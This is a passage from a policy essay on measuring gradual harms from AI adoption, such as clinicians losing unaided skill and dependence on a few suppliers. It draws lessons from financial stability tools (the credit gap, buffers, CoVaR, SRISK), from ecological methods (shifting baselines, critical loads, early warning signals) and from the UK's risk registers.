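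The requirement applies equally to all banks with loans in the country, whether or not they contributed to the boom. Foreign banks must also hold the buffer against their loans there, up to 2.5%, because otherwise they could undercut domestic banks and keep the boom going.

### How well the gap predicted crises

The Basel Committee compared the gap with several alternatives, including property prices, bank profits and bank losses. Losses were a poor guide in good times because banks can go without them in a dangerous boom as well as a mild one.

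Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, found that the gap was the best indicator of when banks should build up capital, but that other measures, such as credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay), were better for deciding when to release it. Spreads jump when banks get into difficulty, whereas the gap can keep rising. In Britain the gap grew from 14.0 to 23.8 points after the crisis began, partly because GDP was falling. An authority that followed the gap alone would have kept the full buffer when banks needed to use it.

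The Basel Committee's figures for 24 banking crises also show where the gap works best. The table gives the number of crises in which the average gap was above 2, the level at which the guide starts to rise.

| Type of crisis | Number | Gap above 2 in the third year before | Gap above 2 in the last year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Other, with domestic causes | 9 | 7 | 7 |
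| Caused by exposure to other countries | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The gap gave early warning of every very severe crisis in the sample, but it missed several crises that came from abroad. German lending was growing slowly before 2007, and the average gap in the year before the crisis was about −11. The buffer guide would therefore have been zero while German banks were exposed to losses elsewhere. The gap can also fall too soon. In Japan it averaged about 12 in the third year before the 1992 crisis but only 2.5 in the last year, when the guide would have been less than 0.2%.

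These results somewhat overstate how well the gap predicts crises, because the Basel Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 partly to fit the same crises. It wanted the buffer to start rising two to three years before a major crisis and to reach its maximum before the crisis began. It also checked for false alarms and found that the gap was mostly below the threshold in normal times. One exception was Germany in the late 1990s, although German banks came under severe strain soon afterwards.

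### Reliability in real time

A boom is easier to recognise once it is over. In 2006, nobody could be sure whether Britain's rising debt was temporary or part of a lasting change in how people borrowed. When economists add later years of data, the filter may produce a different trend for 2006, which changes the estimated gap for that year.

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) investigated this problem in the United States in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* and found that later revisions to the gap were as large as the gap itself. Better data on credit and GDP explained little of this. Most of the revisions occurred because the filter estimates the trend poorly at the end of a series, which is the only part that matters for a decision today.

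This objection is serious if an authority wants to measure how excessive lending is, but it matters less if the authority only wants a warning. An inaccurate estimate can still predict crises, as long as it tends to be high before them and low at other times. The one-sided filter in the Basel Committee's tests uses no data from later years, so the record of 24 crises already reflects most of the resulting error.

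Economists also disagree about whether a trend is necessary. *Re-anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Gonzalez, Marinho and Lima, 2017) re-evaluated the method for 34 countries and proposed an alternative that focuses on growth in the ratio. The Basel Committee had preferred the gap partly because growth rates vary more from quarter to quarter.

### How authorities use the gap now

The EU wrote the buffer into law through a 2013 directive (ESRB, 2014). The current international guidance, the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), keeps the gap as a common reference measure. The Committee expects authorities to calculate the gap, publish it regularly and explain how they reached their decisions. But the gap "does not need to play a dominant role", and authorities must also use judgement and other data.

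An authority therefore does not have to follow the formula. It can leave the buffer at zero when the guide is 2.5%, but it must publicly explain why. The managers of the screening service did not have to explain their inaction to anyone.

Authorities may also require a "positive neutral" buffer, which banks hold even when lending is not excessive. This gives banks some protection even if the gap fails to give a warning, and the authority can release the buffer after a sudden shock unrelated to credit. The Bank of England, for example, cut the UK's buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

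### Measuring one firm's part in a wider loss

The credit gap describes a whole economy and does not show which firms would do the most damage if they failed. Two widely used measures, CoVaR and SRISK, are designed to estimate this from share prices and company accounts.

CoVaR, which Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed, extends an older measure called value at risk. A firm's 5% value at risk is the loss that it should exceed only 5% of the time. CoVaR applies the same idea to the whole financial system on the condition that one particular firm is in distress. Suppose the system's 5% loss is 4% of its value when a bank is having an ordinary week and 7% when the bank is in distress. The difference is the bank's estimated contribution:

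ΔCoVaR = 7% − 4% = 3 percentage points

Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed SRISK, which estimates how much capital a firm would lack after a severe and prolonged fall in the stock market:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − expected fall in equity)

Here k is the share of assets that a firm should hold as capital, often 8%, and equity is the stock market value of the firm. Suppose a bank has £900 billion of debt and £100 billion of equity, and its shares would lose half their value in such a crisis:

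SRISK = 0.08 × £900 billion − 0.92 × £100 billion × 0.5 = £26 billion

Before the crisis, the bank has £20 billion more capital than it needs. The calculation shows a shortfall only when it assumes that the rest of the market is also in trouble. Adding up the shortfalls of the firms that have them gives an estimate for the whole system.

Neither measure proves that a firm causes losses elsewhere. A bank may fall at the same time as the system because both hold the same bad mortgages, and ΔCoVaR cannot distinguish this from losses that spread from the bank. Estimates of extreme losses are also imprecise because extreme weeks are rare. Firms without traded shares have no market price to use, and investors who expect a government rescue may keep a dangerous bank's share price high.

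For gradual harm, the most important weakness of both measures is that markets are often calm while risks build up. Low volatility makes them look reassuring and may encourage firms to borrow more. Adrian and Brunnermeier tried to correct for this by predicting future ΔCoVaR from slower-moving characteristics, such as a firm's size, borrowing and reliance on short-term funding.

### Risk dashboards

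Since 2012 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has published a risk dashboard, normally every quarter. Its charts cover subjects such as economic growth, household and company debt, banks' funding, market prices and the finances of banks and insurers. The dashboard doesn't combine them into a single number, so a reader can see that household debt is rising even if banks are very profitable.

The dashboard includes a composite indicator of systemic stress, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines measures of strain in different financial markets. It gives more weight to strains that occur together, so it is higher when shares, bonds and currencies are all strained at once than when the same amount of strain is spread over several months. A register that ranks each risk separately has no equivalent. However, the indicator describes current conditions and can stay low while debts accumulate.

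The ESRB says that the dashboard is not an early warning system and that users should not draw mechanical conclusions from it. The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations, and authorities that receive a recommendation must act or explain why they have not. But authorities do not have to respond in a particular way when a chart on the dashboard reaches a particular level. Public warnings often have the same limitation. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) cautioned that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction. It was up to each government to decide how to respond.

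### Monitoring AI in finance

Financial authorities have begun to apply some of these methods to AI. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports on a survey of FSB members that received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on how financial firms use AI, mostly through surveys of the firms. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none did so more often. Most of these surveys and reporting schemes were voluntary, so firms that wanted to conceal problems could decline to answer.

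Authorities also defined AI differently, and firms did not always classify it consistently. One bank may count a model it bought and modified as its own, while another may count such a model as the supplier's. These differences make dependence on suppliers harder to measure.

The best evidence of growing concentration comes from two surveys of UK firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The three most common suppliers of AI models accounted for 18% of the suppliers that firms named in 2022 and 44% in 2024. Over the same period, the share of AI applications provided by outside companies rose from 17% to 33%. The authorities could detect this change without an outage or other incident because they had asked firms similar questions in both surveys.

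Market concentration alone does not show that firms have become dependent because their alternatives have weakened. Firms rated only about 16% of the applications from outside suppliers as highly material to their business, and a firm that uses a popular model may be able to switch to another in a week. The FSB found little evidence that authorities were assessing in depth how easily firms could replace their AI services. Authorities that asked which services were critical tended to rely on firms' own judgement.

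The FSB proposes more direct indicators. Authorities could count the critical AI services that depend on a single supplier, or the major banks whose critical operations rely on outside AI. They could also compare the cost and performance of alternative models. The supply chain has several layers, so an authority would need to look beyond the company named in the contract. A bank might buy similar tools from three firms and later find that all three run on the same cloud service.

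It is harder to tell whether AI is making firms behave alike. If many investment funds use the same model, they may all sell at the same time, but the FSB says no direct measure of this is available yet. As a substitute, authorities could track how many firms use each widely used model. The FSB also cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Outages let researchers observe what traders do when a tool disappears without warning, but short outages cannot show whether a firm could manage without the tool for a month.

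In June 2026 the FSB turned from what authorities should monitor to what financial firms should do, opening a consultation on its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The final version, published on 15 October, identifies deskilling and dependence on suppliers among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT's news report *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Deskilling is a notable addition because the governance indicators in the 2025 report covered AI models, automated decisions and supervisors' findings but did not include a test of what staff could do unaided.

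The final version contains 12 voluntary practices. According to DIGIT's summary, they include testing AI systems regularly and maintaining effective human supervision. A bank could test its systems thoroughly while the people who supervise them became less able to notice errors. To prevent this, the bank would have to interpret "effective" as requiring it to test the supervisors as well.

The practices do not create anything like the capital buffer. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that, at the consultation stage, the FSB did not intend them as an international standard or as a response to the risks of the most advanced models. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), an industry body, welcomed the recognition that failing to adopt AI may create its own risks, and asked that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive rules. That request is reasonable while so little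 is known about which practices work, but voluntary practices leave each bank to decide how much deskilling is too much.

### What could carry over to AI harms

Mandatory reporting would probably be the most useful practice to borrow. Authorities can calculate the credit gap because lenders have to report their loans. A regulator could also require figures on trainee lawyers or on clinicians' skill without AI. Measuring dependence on suppliers might require a law that covers the suppliers too. Some authorities told the FSB that AI companies are difficult to monitor because they fall outside financial regulation.

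Somebody also needs a mandate to look after the whole profession or sector. A bank supervisor can require more capital from a bank that has done nothing wrong, because the supervisor's objective includes the stability of other banks. A legal regulator that only disciplines individual misconduct could have no power to act if the supply of trained lawyers disappeared.

With data and a mandate, a regulator could link an indicator of skill to a response. Suppose hospitals must run 10% of screening sessions without AI while clinicians' skill index is 95 or above. As the index falls from 95 to 85, the required share rises in a straight line to 80%:

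unaided share = 10% + 7% × (95 − skill index)

At an index of 90, clinicians would work unaided in 45% of sessions. With the invented rates of learning and forgetting from the earlier model of the screening service, skill would stop falling at about 88, with clinicians working unaided in about 59% of sessions. The rule would prevent a collapse in skill, but it would also deprive many patients of whatever benefit the AI provides. A regulator that considered this too great a loss would have to accept a lower level of skill or find a more efficient form of practice. It helps to write the rule in advance because people then have to face this choice before the decline begins.

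A rule for skill would need to start tightening earlier than the capital buffer does, or require some practice at all times, much as a positive neutral buffer requires some capital in normal times. Banks have up to a year to raise capital, but in the same model clinicians need more than two and a half years of unaided work to recover from 85 to 95.

The reasoning behind SRISK could also help, even though skill has no share price. Suppose ten hospitals each need to read 100 scans a day but can read only 60 without AI. Each plans to send the other 40 to its neighbours if its system fails. This works if one hospital has an outage and the other nine can each take four or five extra scans. But if all ten use the same supplier and it fails, together they fall 400 readings a day short. A health ministry could calculate this shortfall from two figures per hospital, whereas each hospital's register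 would list its neighbours as a satisfactory backup.

### What finance has that AI lacks

The Basel Committee's series for British credit begins in 1963. Few professions have comparable records of how well people worked before AI, so a regulator could not test an indicator of skill against decades of data.

Credit also has a common unit. A pound lent to a shopkeeper and a pound lent to a homebuyer add up to two pounds of debt, even if one loan is riskier. A radiologist's ability to find a tumour and a lawyer's ability to draft a contract can't be added together in this way. Measuring each profession separately would be more sensible, as some bank authorities already do for particular kinds of lending. The Basel Committee notes that an optional buffer for one sector, such as housing loans, can build protection early and may be easier to introduce than a requirement for all lending.

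The credit gap's moving trend would be a bad model for measures of skill, because slow change shifts the trend too and so shrinks the gap. The Basel Committee uses a moving trend because an economy may safely take on more debt as its financial system develops. Britain's trend rose from 110.1 to 136.3 between early 1999 and the third quarter of 2007. Measured against the 1999 trend, the gap when the crisis began would have been about 40 points instead of 14.

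The Hodrick-Prescott filter would miss a perfectly steady decline entirely. If a skill index fell by one point every quarter from the start of the record, the trend would be the same straight line, and the gap between them would always be zero. The filter detects booms because they depart from an earlier path, but deskilling may proceed at a constant rate from the day an organisation adopts AI. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, provided somebody periodically checks whether the old standard is still worth keeping.

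The lack of observed crises is harder to overcome. Debt built up gradually, but economists could check the gap's warnings against 24 banking crises because each had an approximate starting date. A profession that slowly loses a skill may never have such a date, and for gradual disempowerment, there are no past cases in which AI replaced most human participation. Hospitals can at least find out how much skill they need by switching off the AI in controlled drills. No similar drill could show how much influence citizens need to keep over a government, so legislators would have to set that limit without past failures to guide them.

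## What ecology offers: slow loss and warning signals

A fishery can shrink slightly every year for decades, or it can collapse within a few seasons. Ecologists measure slow loss by comparing the present with a fixed reference point and by adding up impacts that look harmless separately. They try to anticipate collapse by looking for early warning signals, which are statistical changes in a system's fluctuations that may precede an abrupt shift. The methods for slow loss suit deskilling fairly well. Early warning signals have performed poorly outside controlled experiments, and a profession that loses its skills smoothly may never produce such a signal.

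### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of biologists resets its baseline, much as the managers of the screening service did every quarter. He called this "shifting baselines". He later explained in The Solutions Journal that each generation judges change against the world it first saw and commonly ignores earlier baselines. If a fish stock falls by 30% during each of three successive careers, each biologist sees a loss of 30%, but the total loss is 66%.

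Staff turnover can produce this effect much faster. If the screening service appointed a new head every two years, each would see clinicians' unaided skill fall by about 15%, but the total fall over six years would be 38%. Pauly wanted biologists to treat old accounts of catches as evidence. A hospital could keep its old test results, examination papers and training logs for the same purpose.

A fixed baseline is little use if nobody measures what is changing. On the Baltic coast, small fish called sticklebacks have spread through areas that perch and pike used to dominate. *A spatial regime shift from predator to prey dominance* suggests that the change went relatively unnoticed partly because it was gradual. The regular monitoring programme also left out small fish and concentrated on inner waters that the sticklebacks had not reached. Similarly, a hospital that tested only its senior clinicians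 could miss a generation of juniors who had never learned to work without AI.

### Critical loads and cumulative effects

Pollution regulators have to deal with harms to which many people each contribute a little. One of their tools is the critical load, the largest amount of a pollutant that a habitat can receive without significant harm, as far as scientists know. They compare it with the total that arrives from all sources:

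exceedance = total pollution received − critical load

Suppose a heath can tolerate 10 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year, its critical load, and already receives 8 kg. The local authority approves any new farm that would add less than 1% of the critical load, or 0.1 kg. Thirty farms that would each add 0.09 kg apply, and all of them get permits. The heath then receives 10.7 kg, which harms its plants even though every farm met the rule.

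A cumulative effects assessment would have caught this, because assessors add the effects of a proposed project to those of past, existing and reasonably foreseeable projects and judge the total. The first 22 farms would bring the heath to 9.98 kg, so the 23rd would exceed the critical load. Its owner could fairly object that it pollutes no more than the others. An authority that expected thirty applications could avoid this objection by dividing the remaining 2 kg among them at the start. Assessors also have to decide how far back to look, because the baseline shifts again if they treat all existing pollution as natural background.

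Hospitals could assess AI tools in the same way. Suppose each new tool handles 5% of the cases that junior doctors would otherwise learn from, and the hospital approves each one because 5% seems tolerable. After ten approvals, the juniors have lost half their practice. A cumulative assessment would compare the practice that remains with the minimum a junior needs. Ecologists can estimate critical loads by adding nitrogen to test plots and watching the plants. To estimate the minimum for junior doctors, medical schools would need trials in which trainees got different amounts of unaided practice.

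The method also requires an authority that sees every application, as when farms apply for permits. A law firm can stop training junior lawyers without asking anyone's permission.

### Planetary boundaries

The planetary boundaries framework sets fixed limits, at the scale of the whole Earth, on nine processes, including climate change, biodiversity loss and freshwater use. Scientists track each process with one or more measurements and compare them with conditions in the Holocene, the period of stable climate in which human civilisation developed. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), a companion to the institute's annual assessment, humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries. The 2025 assessment was the first to include ocean acidification among them.

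For each measurement, the framework has a boundary, where risk begins to increase, and a high-risk line further on. The boundary for carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is 350 parts per million. The concentration was 423 in the 2025 assessment, and the high-risk line is 450, as reported in Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*. The world had therefore gone 73% of the way from one line to the other:

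(423 − 350) ÷ (450 − 350) = 0.73

This way of expressing a limit is useful when nobody knows exactly where serious harm begins. The screening service might set its boundary at a skill index of 95 and its high-risk line at 80. An index of 87 would put it about halfway between them. The service could report the index without estimating the probability of any event, and the figure would get worse each quarter as skill declined.

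The lines are partly judgements about how much risk is acceptable, and the framework does not oblige any government to act when the world crosses one. Its Holocene baseline is easier to defend than a baseline for work would be, because most people want a stable climate but few want every profession to keep all the skills it had in 2020.

### How slower recovery can warn of a collapse

A fixed limit does not show whether a system is about to change abruptly. Some systems have a tipping point, a level of pressure at which their current state stops being stable. As a system approaches its tipping point, it often takes longer to recover from small disturbances, a pattern ecologists call critical slowing down.

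Suppose a clinic normally has 100 people on its waiting list, and an outbreak of flu adds 20. If the clinic clears half the excess each week, 10 extra patients are still waiting after one week and 5 after two. If it clears only a tenth, 18 are still waiting after one week and about 16 after two. A clinic that recovers this slowly is likely to face another outbreak before it has cleared the backlog from the first.

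Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, set out a simple model of this process:

next deviation = φ × current deviation + noise

A deviation is the distance from the normal level, and noise means new random disturbances. The number φ (phi) is the share of a deviation that remains one step later, so 1 − φ is the rate of return to normal. In the clinic, φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

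The model also predicts how much the system fluctuates. Multiplying a quantity by φ multiplies its variance by φ², and the variance of independent noise adds to the total. Once the variance has settled at a constant value:

variance = φ² × variance + noise variance

variance = noise variance ÷ (1 − φ²)

| φ | Share of a deviation recovered per step | Steps for a deviation to halve | Variance as a multiple of noise variance |
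|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 1.9 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 69 | 50.25 |

The variance almost quadruples as φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although the disturbances are no larger. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and in this model it equals φ. An ecologist who sees both variance and autocorrelation rising may suspect that a system is losing its ability to recover, even without knowing why.

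### Experiments with yeast and a lake

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) reports that the predicted signals appeared when the researchers pushed laboratory yeast towards collapse. Yeast cells break down sugar outside their walls, so each cell benefits from the sugar its neighbours break down, and a population that becomes too sparse dies out. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sugar solution. At a "dilution factor" of 750, they moved one part in 750, so raising the factor had the same effect as raising the death rate.

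They first located the tipping point. At a factor of 250, populations always survived. Between 500 and 1,600, they survived only if they started above a critical density, and at higher factors they always collapsed. They then measured how the density of at least 46 populations fluctuated over five days. From a factor of about 1,000, the fluctuations grew more than fourfold relative to the average density as the populations neared the tipping point. The typical duration of a fluctuation rose from less than two days to more than a week.

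Dai and colleagues also gave a one-day salt shock to some populations at dilution factors from 250 to 825. Those at the low factors recovered, but those at the higher ones died out. The shock therefore revealed fragile populations at factors where ordinary fluctuations had not yet grown much.

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested warning signals on a whole lake. Small fish dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass to prey on them. The researchers added 42 more bass in 2008 and 2009, and the bass then bred. Over three summers the small fish declined, larger species of zooplankton took over, and the amount of algae swung up and down. Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, an indicator of algae, every five minutes. The researchers took the same measurements in a nearby lake they left alone, so they could rule out the weather as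 a cause.

Variance was much higher in the altered lake for most of 2009 and early 2010. The signals appeared after the food web had begun to change, but more than a year before it finished changing. The experiment did not test whether anyone could have reversed the change after seeing the signals. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they created ideal conditions for detection, with slow pressure, frequent measurements and a second lake for comparison. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* adds that the method requires intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every ecosystem.

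### Why the signals often fail

Researchers usually cannot push an ecosystem towards collapse, so many have looked for signals in records of past collapses. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue that this can produce false evidence. They compare it with a California trial in which an expert testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The defendant matched, but in a large population several innocent people might match too.

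Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations in an environment that never deteriorated and selected 266 that had died out by chance. These populations were more likely than the others to show rising variance and autocorrelation, although no tipping point was approaching. A population that dies out by chance must first drift far from its normal size, and that drift can look like slow recovery. Someone who searched for signals only in companies that had failed after an AI outage would also risk mistaking chance for a warning signal. The yeast experiment avoided this mistake because the researchers measured all the replicate populations, not just the ones that collapsed.

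Long-term field data are a harder test of warning signals. *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (Burthe, Henrys and colleagues, 2016) examined 126 records of plankton, fish and birds from British lakes and the North Sea, covering 39 years on average. It identified turning points, meaning significant changes in a population's trend, and checked whether a signal had come first.

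| Outcome | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal before a turning point | 9% | 13% |
| Signal but no turning point | 53% | 47% |
| Turning point but no signal | 38% | 40% |

Only about one in seven variance signals and one in five autocorrelation signals came before a turning point, so a manager who responded to every signal would mostly have responded to false alarms. Both indicators also missed at least three-quarters of the turning points.

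These results do not refute the theory, since a turning point is not necessarily a tipping point, but they raise the question of how often it applies. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) classified the changes in nine well-studied lakes and found that few met the criteria for a tipping point. Most indicators predicted change no better than chance. Methods that combined several species did slightly better, and a machine learning model performed poorly.

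The most recent test produced a similar result with much more frequent measurements. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes inside ten beehives in northern Italy. Parasitic mites infested five of the hives, which eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The table shows the probability that each indicator would rank a randomly chosen collapsing hive as more at risk than a randomly chosen surviving one. Guessing would score 0.50.

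| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The simplest indicator, a fall in average temperature, did best, but its score of 0.66 is modest and ten hives are too few to be sure of it. Simulations of a bee colony helped explain the failure. The signals existed in the model but took about 1,600 days of data to become statistically significant, and a colony with mites can collapse within one or two years.

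The absence of a signal does not show that a system is safe either. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain in their review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, that a sudden shock, a run of bad luck or a very rapid change in conditions can cause a collapse without recovery slowing first. In some systems, recovery even speeds up before a collapse. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show that a signal may stay hidden until very late if researchers measure a variable only loosely connected to the part of the system that is becoming unstable.

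Marten Scheffer, an ecologist who helped develop the theory, had already become more cautious about prediction. He told Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, that chance plays a part in shifts, so nobody can predict them, but that researchers can measure whether a system is losing vitality. He and his colleagues had started to call these measurements "indicators of resilience" instead of "early warning signals".

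### Why smooth deskilling gives no signal

Deskilling may not involve a tipping point at all. In the earlier model of the screening service, the share of sessions that use AI, a, determines how quickly skill recovers from a disturbance. If an unusually good training course raises skill by a few points, the share of the gain that remains a quarter later is:

φ = 0.90 + 0.08 × a

With AI in 80% of sessions, φ is 0.964. It stays constant as skill falls from 100 towards its long-run level of 56, because it depends on how much the clinicians use AI, not on their remaining skill. Random disturbances therefore last as long when the skill index is 90 as when it is 60. Monitoring only for slower recovery would give no warning while the service lost almost half its skill.

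The same model can also produce a false alarm, because it has no tipping point but can show the signs of one. If the service gradually moved from no AI to using AI in every session, φ would rise from 0.90 to 0.98 and the long-run variance would rise from about 5 to 25 times the noise variance, as an ecologist would expect near a tipping point. In this model, recovery slows because clinicians get less of the practice that corrects their lapses, and skill declines smoothly throughout. In both cases, the skill index itself would be much more informative than its fluctuations.

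Some forms of dependence on AI could have tipping points. In Lambiotte's model, a population that has switched to AI does not switch back when the original conditions return. A profession might also resemble the yeast. Junior lawyers learn from senior ones, so if the number of seniors fell below some critical level, the profession might fail to train enough replacements and keep shrinking.

Even then, a service would rarely have enough data to predict it. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report a guideline of at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance or autocorrelation. A service that tested its clinicians every quarter would need 7.5 to 12.5 years to make one estimate, and several more years to see whether it was rising. In the original example, skill fell below 80 within three years. Missing tests would add to the problem, because gaps and outliers can distort these indicators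 (*Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators*).

Online learning produces far more data. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) applies the method to students' scores in mathematics practice. About 78% of the students with early signals later went through a major change in performance. The usefulness of that figure depends on how many students without signals changed as much. The signals also do not indicate the direction of the change. Scores may become unstable before a decline or before a breakthrough to a higher level, so an employer who saw the same pattern in staff using AI would not know whether it was a warning.

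### Switching the AI off

Ecologists can measure recovery more directly by deliberately disturbing a system. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe slowing recovery from a small, controlled disturbance as the most direct signal that a tipping point is near. This signal is also less easily confused with an increase in outside disturbances, which raises variance even in a stable system. The nearest equivalent for AI is to observe how an organisation copes during an outage or a planned period without the AI system.

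Suppose a screening service read 80 scans a day before it adopted AI. It now switches the AI off for several weeks each year and counts how many scans clinicians read each day to the old standard. On the first day of the first test they read 40, which is 40 below the old rate. That gap then shrinks by 20% a day as they remember how to work unaided. A year later they again read 40 on the first day, but the gap shrinks by only 10% a day.

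| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read on the first day | 40 | 40 |
| Share of the gap closed per day | 20% | 10% |
| Days until the gap is below 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total scans lost during recovery | 200 | 400 |

The total loss is the first day's gap divided by the share of the remaining gap that staff close each day. That share halves between the tests, so the total loss doubles. A one-day drill would have missed this decline because the first day's gap was the same both times.

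A third possibility is that output climbs to 65 scans a day and stays there. The quick improvement would probably come from staff getting used to the old procedures again. The remaining gap of 15 would suggest lost skill. Managers therefore need to record the size of the first drop, the speed of recovery and the level at which output settles.

Unplanned outages can be studied without having to be arranged, and they are realistic because they catch people unprepared. However, they vary in length and may happen at unusually busy or quiet times. If an outage lasts two hours, staff can put off difficult work until the system returns, so an organisation may seem to cope well when it has only waited. A planned test can last too long for staff to put the work off, but they may prepare for it.

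Planned tests can also hurt people. The salt shock used to measure the yeast populations' resilience killed some of them, and a hospital cannot take that risk with its patients. It could start by switching the AI off for one team for half a day. It could also leave the AI running, hide its answers from clinicians until they had recorded their own, and compare the two before patients got their results. This second approach would protect patients from most missed growths, but it would not test whether the hospital could manage its appointments, records and staffing without the system.

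A comparison group would help here as much as it did in the lake experiment. If the service recovered more slowly in its second test, the cause might be a change in staff or a more difficult group of patients. Managers could check for this by comparing the service with a similar hospital that had kept more unaided practice. The Norwegian colonoscopy study had no comparison group.

Slower recovery in these tests is direct evidence of growing dependence on the AI, but it does not show that a collapse is near. The theory of critical slowing down cannot support that prediction here because it concerns small disturbances to a system that otherwise stays the same, and switching off the AI changes how the whole service works.

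The test also misses clinicians who read scans well on their own but accept a wrong answer from a system they have learned to trust. A hospital could check for this by planting errors in the system's answers, if a second reader corrected any that the clinicians missed.

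## Running an event register and a chronic-risk assessment together

A hospital that tests how well its clinicians work without AI needs a place to record the results and someone responsible for acting on them. The UK government faces a similar problem nationally. It keeps one public document for emergencies and another for slow-moving risks, and it now requires officials to show how the slow-moving risks make emergencies worse.

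### How the UK separated acute and chronic risks

The UK government has published a National Risk Register since 2008, as the public version of a classified assessment. The *National Risk Register 2023* covers only acute risks, which it defines as "discrete events requiring an emergency response". It leaves out chronic risks, meaning long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, communities, national security or people's way of life. The government's list of chronic risks includes climate change and the effects of AI.

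The government said that emergency planners would find a shorter list easier to use, and that chronic risks needed a separate process. This is sensible, because a fire service can prepare for a flood of a given size but can do little with an entry about the ageing population.

The scoring method also suits events much better. For each risk, a department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimates the chance that it will happen at least once within two years for attacks, or five years for accidents and natural hazards. Any chance above 25% gets the highest likelihood score, because the government expects all the scenarios to be fairly unlikely. A decline that had already begun would get that score in every edition, whether it was fast or slow.

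However, the separation interrupted work on how the two kinds of risk affect each other. The UK Government paused a project on how long-term trends interact with some of the acute risks, according to its *Resilience to long-term trends and transitions to 2050*, and noted that it was now looking at acute and chronic risks separately. The first full assessment of chronic risks came out in July 2025, about two years after the register that had excluded them.

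### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists 26 risks under seven themes, from terrorism to plant pests. It has full entries for all of them except end-to-end encryption, because the government is still reviewing its analysis of that risk. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed a new method for the analysis because they considered these risks too systemic and long-lasting for probabilistic assessment to work well.

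Officials first gather published evidence and ask experts to challenge it. They then use scenarios and workshops to imagine how each risk might develop. Finally, they map which acute and chronic risks are likely to affect one another, and mark whether each risk makes the other better or worse. A typical entry contains a definition, current evidence, examples of vulnerabilities and countermeasures, possible futures and a diagram of connections.

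Scenarios are useful when there is little data, and the government has continued to use them for AI. In July 2026 the Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios for testing policies (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). But a scenario can only show what a decline might lead to, and officials would need measurements to find out whether it had started.

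The AI entry focuses on the most advanced models. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, job losses and a possible fall in income tax revenue. It mentions deskilling once, as a possible benefit, when the UK Government suggests that some roles may become more accessible "through deskilling of positions by AI". This is an older sense of the word, in which a job comes to require less skill, so more people can do it. The entry does not discuss workers who lose skills their jobs still require.

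The entry has no likelihood or impact score, no threshold, no indicator officials have committed to tracking, and no named owner. The government calls monitoring AI's influence on employment "crucial" but does not specify what to measure or who should do it. The entry's most prominent figure is the growth in computing power used to train AI models, which does not measure any effect on people.

Other entries include some of the necessary numbers. The one on skills shortages reports that 60% of employers had trained staff in the previous year, compared with 65–66% between 2011 and 2017, which is evidence that the inflow of skill is shrinking. The entry on large technology companies reports that two firms controlled 70–90% of the UK cloud computing market in 2023, which is relevant to dependence. Neither entry sets a level at which somebody would have to respond. The government intended the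 analysis as a planning aid, so it would be unfair to treat this as an oversight. The government advises organisations to choose several chronic risks, imagine their combined effects over periods that could reach 20 years or more, and consider how they could monitor their own responses.

The analysis is also a snapshot. The government plans to publish another before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029. If four years passed between editions, the skill index in the original screening example would fall from 100 to 72.

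### The 2026 register's link to chronic risks

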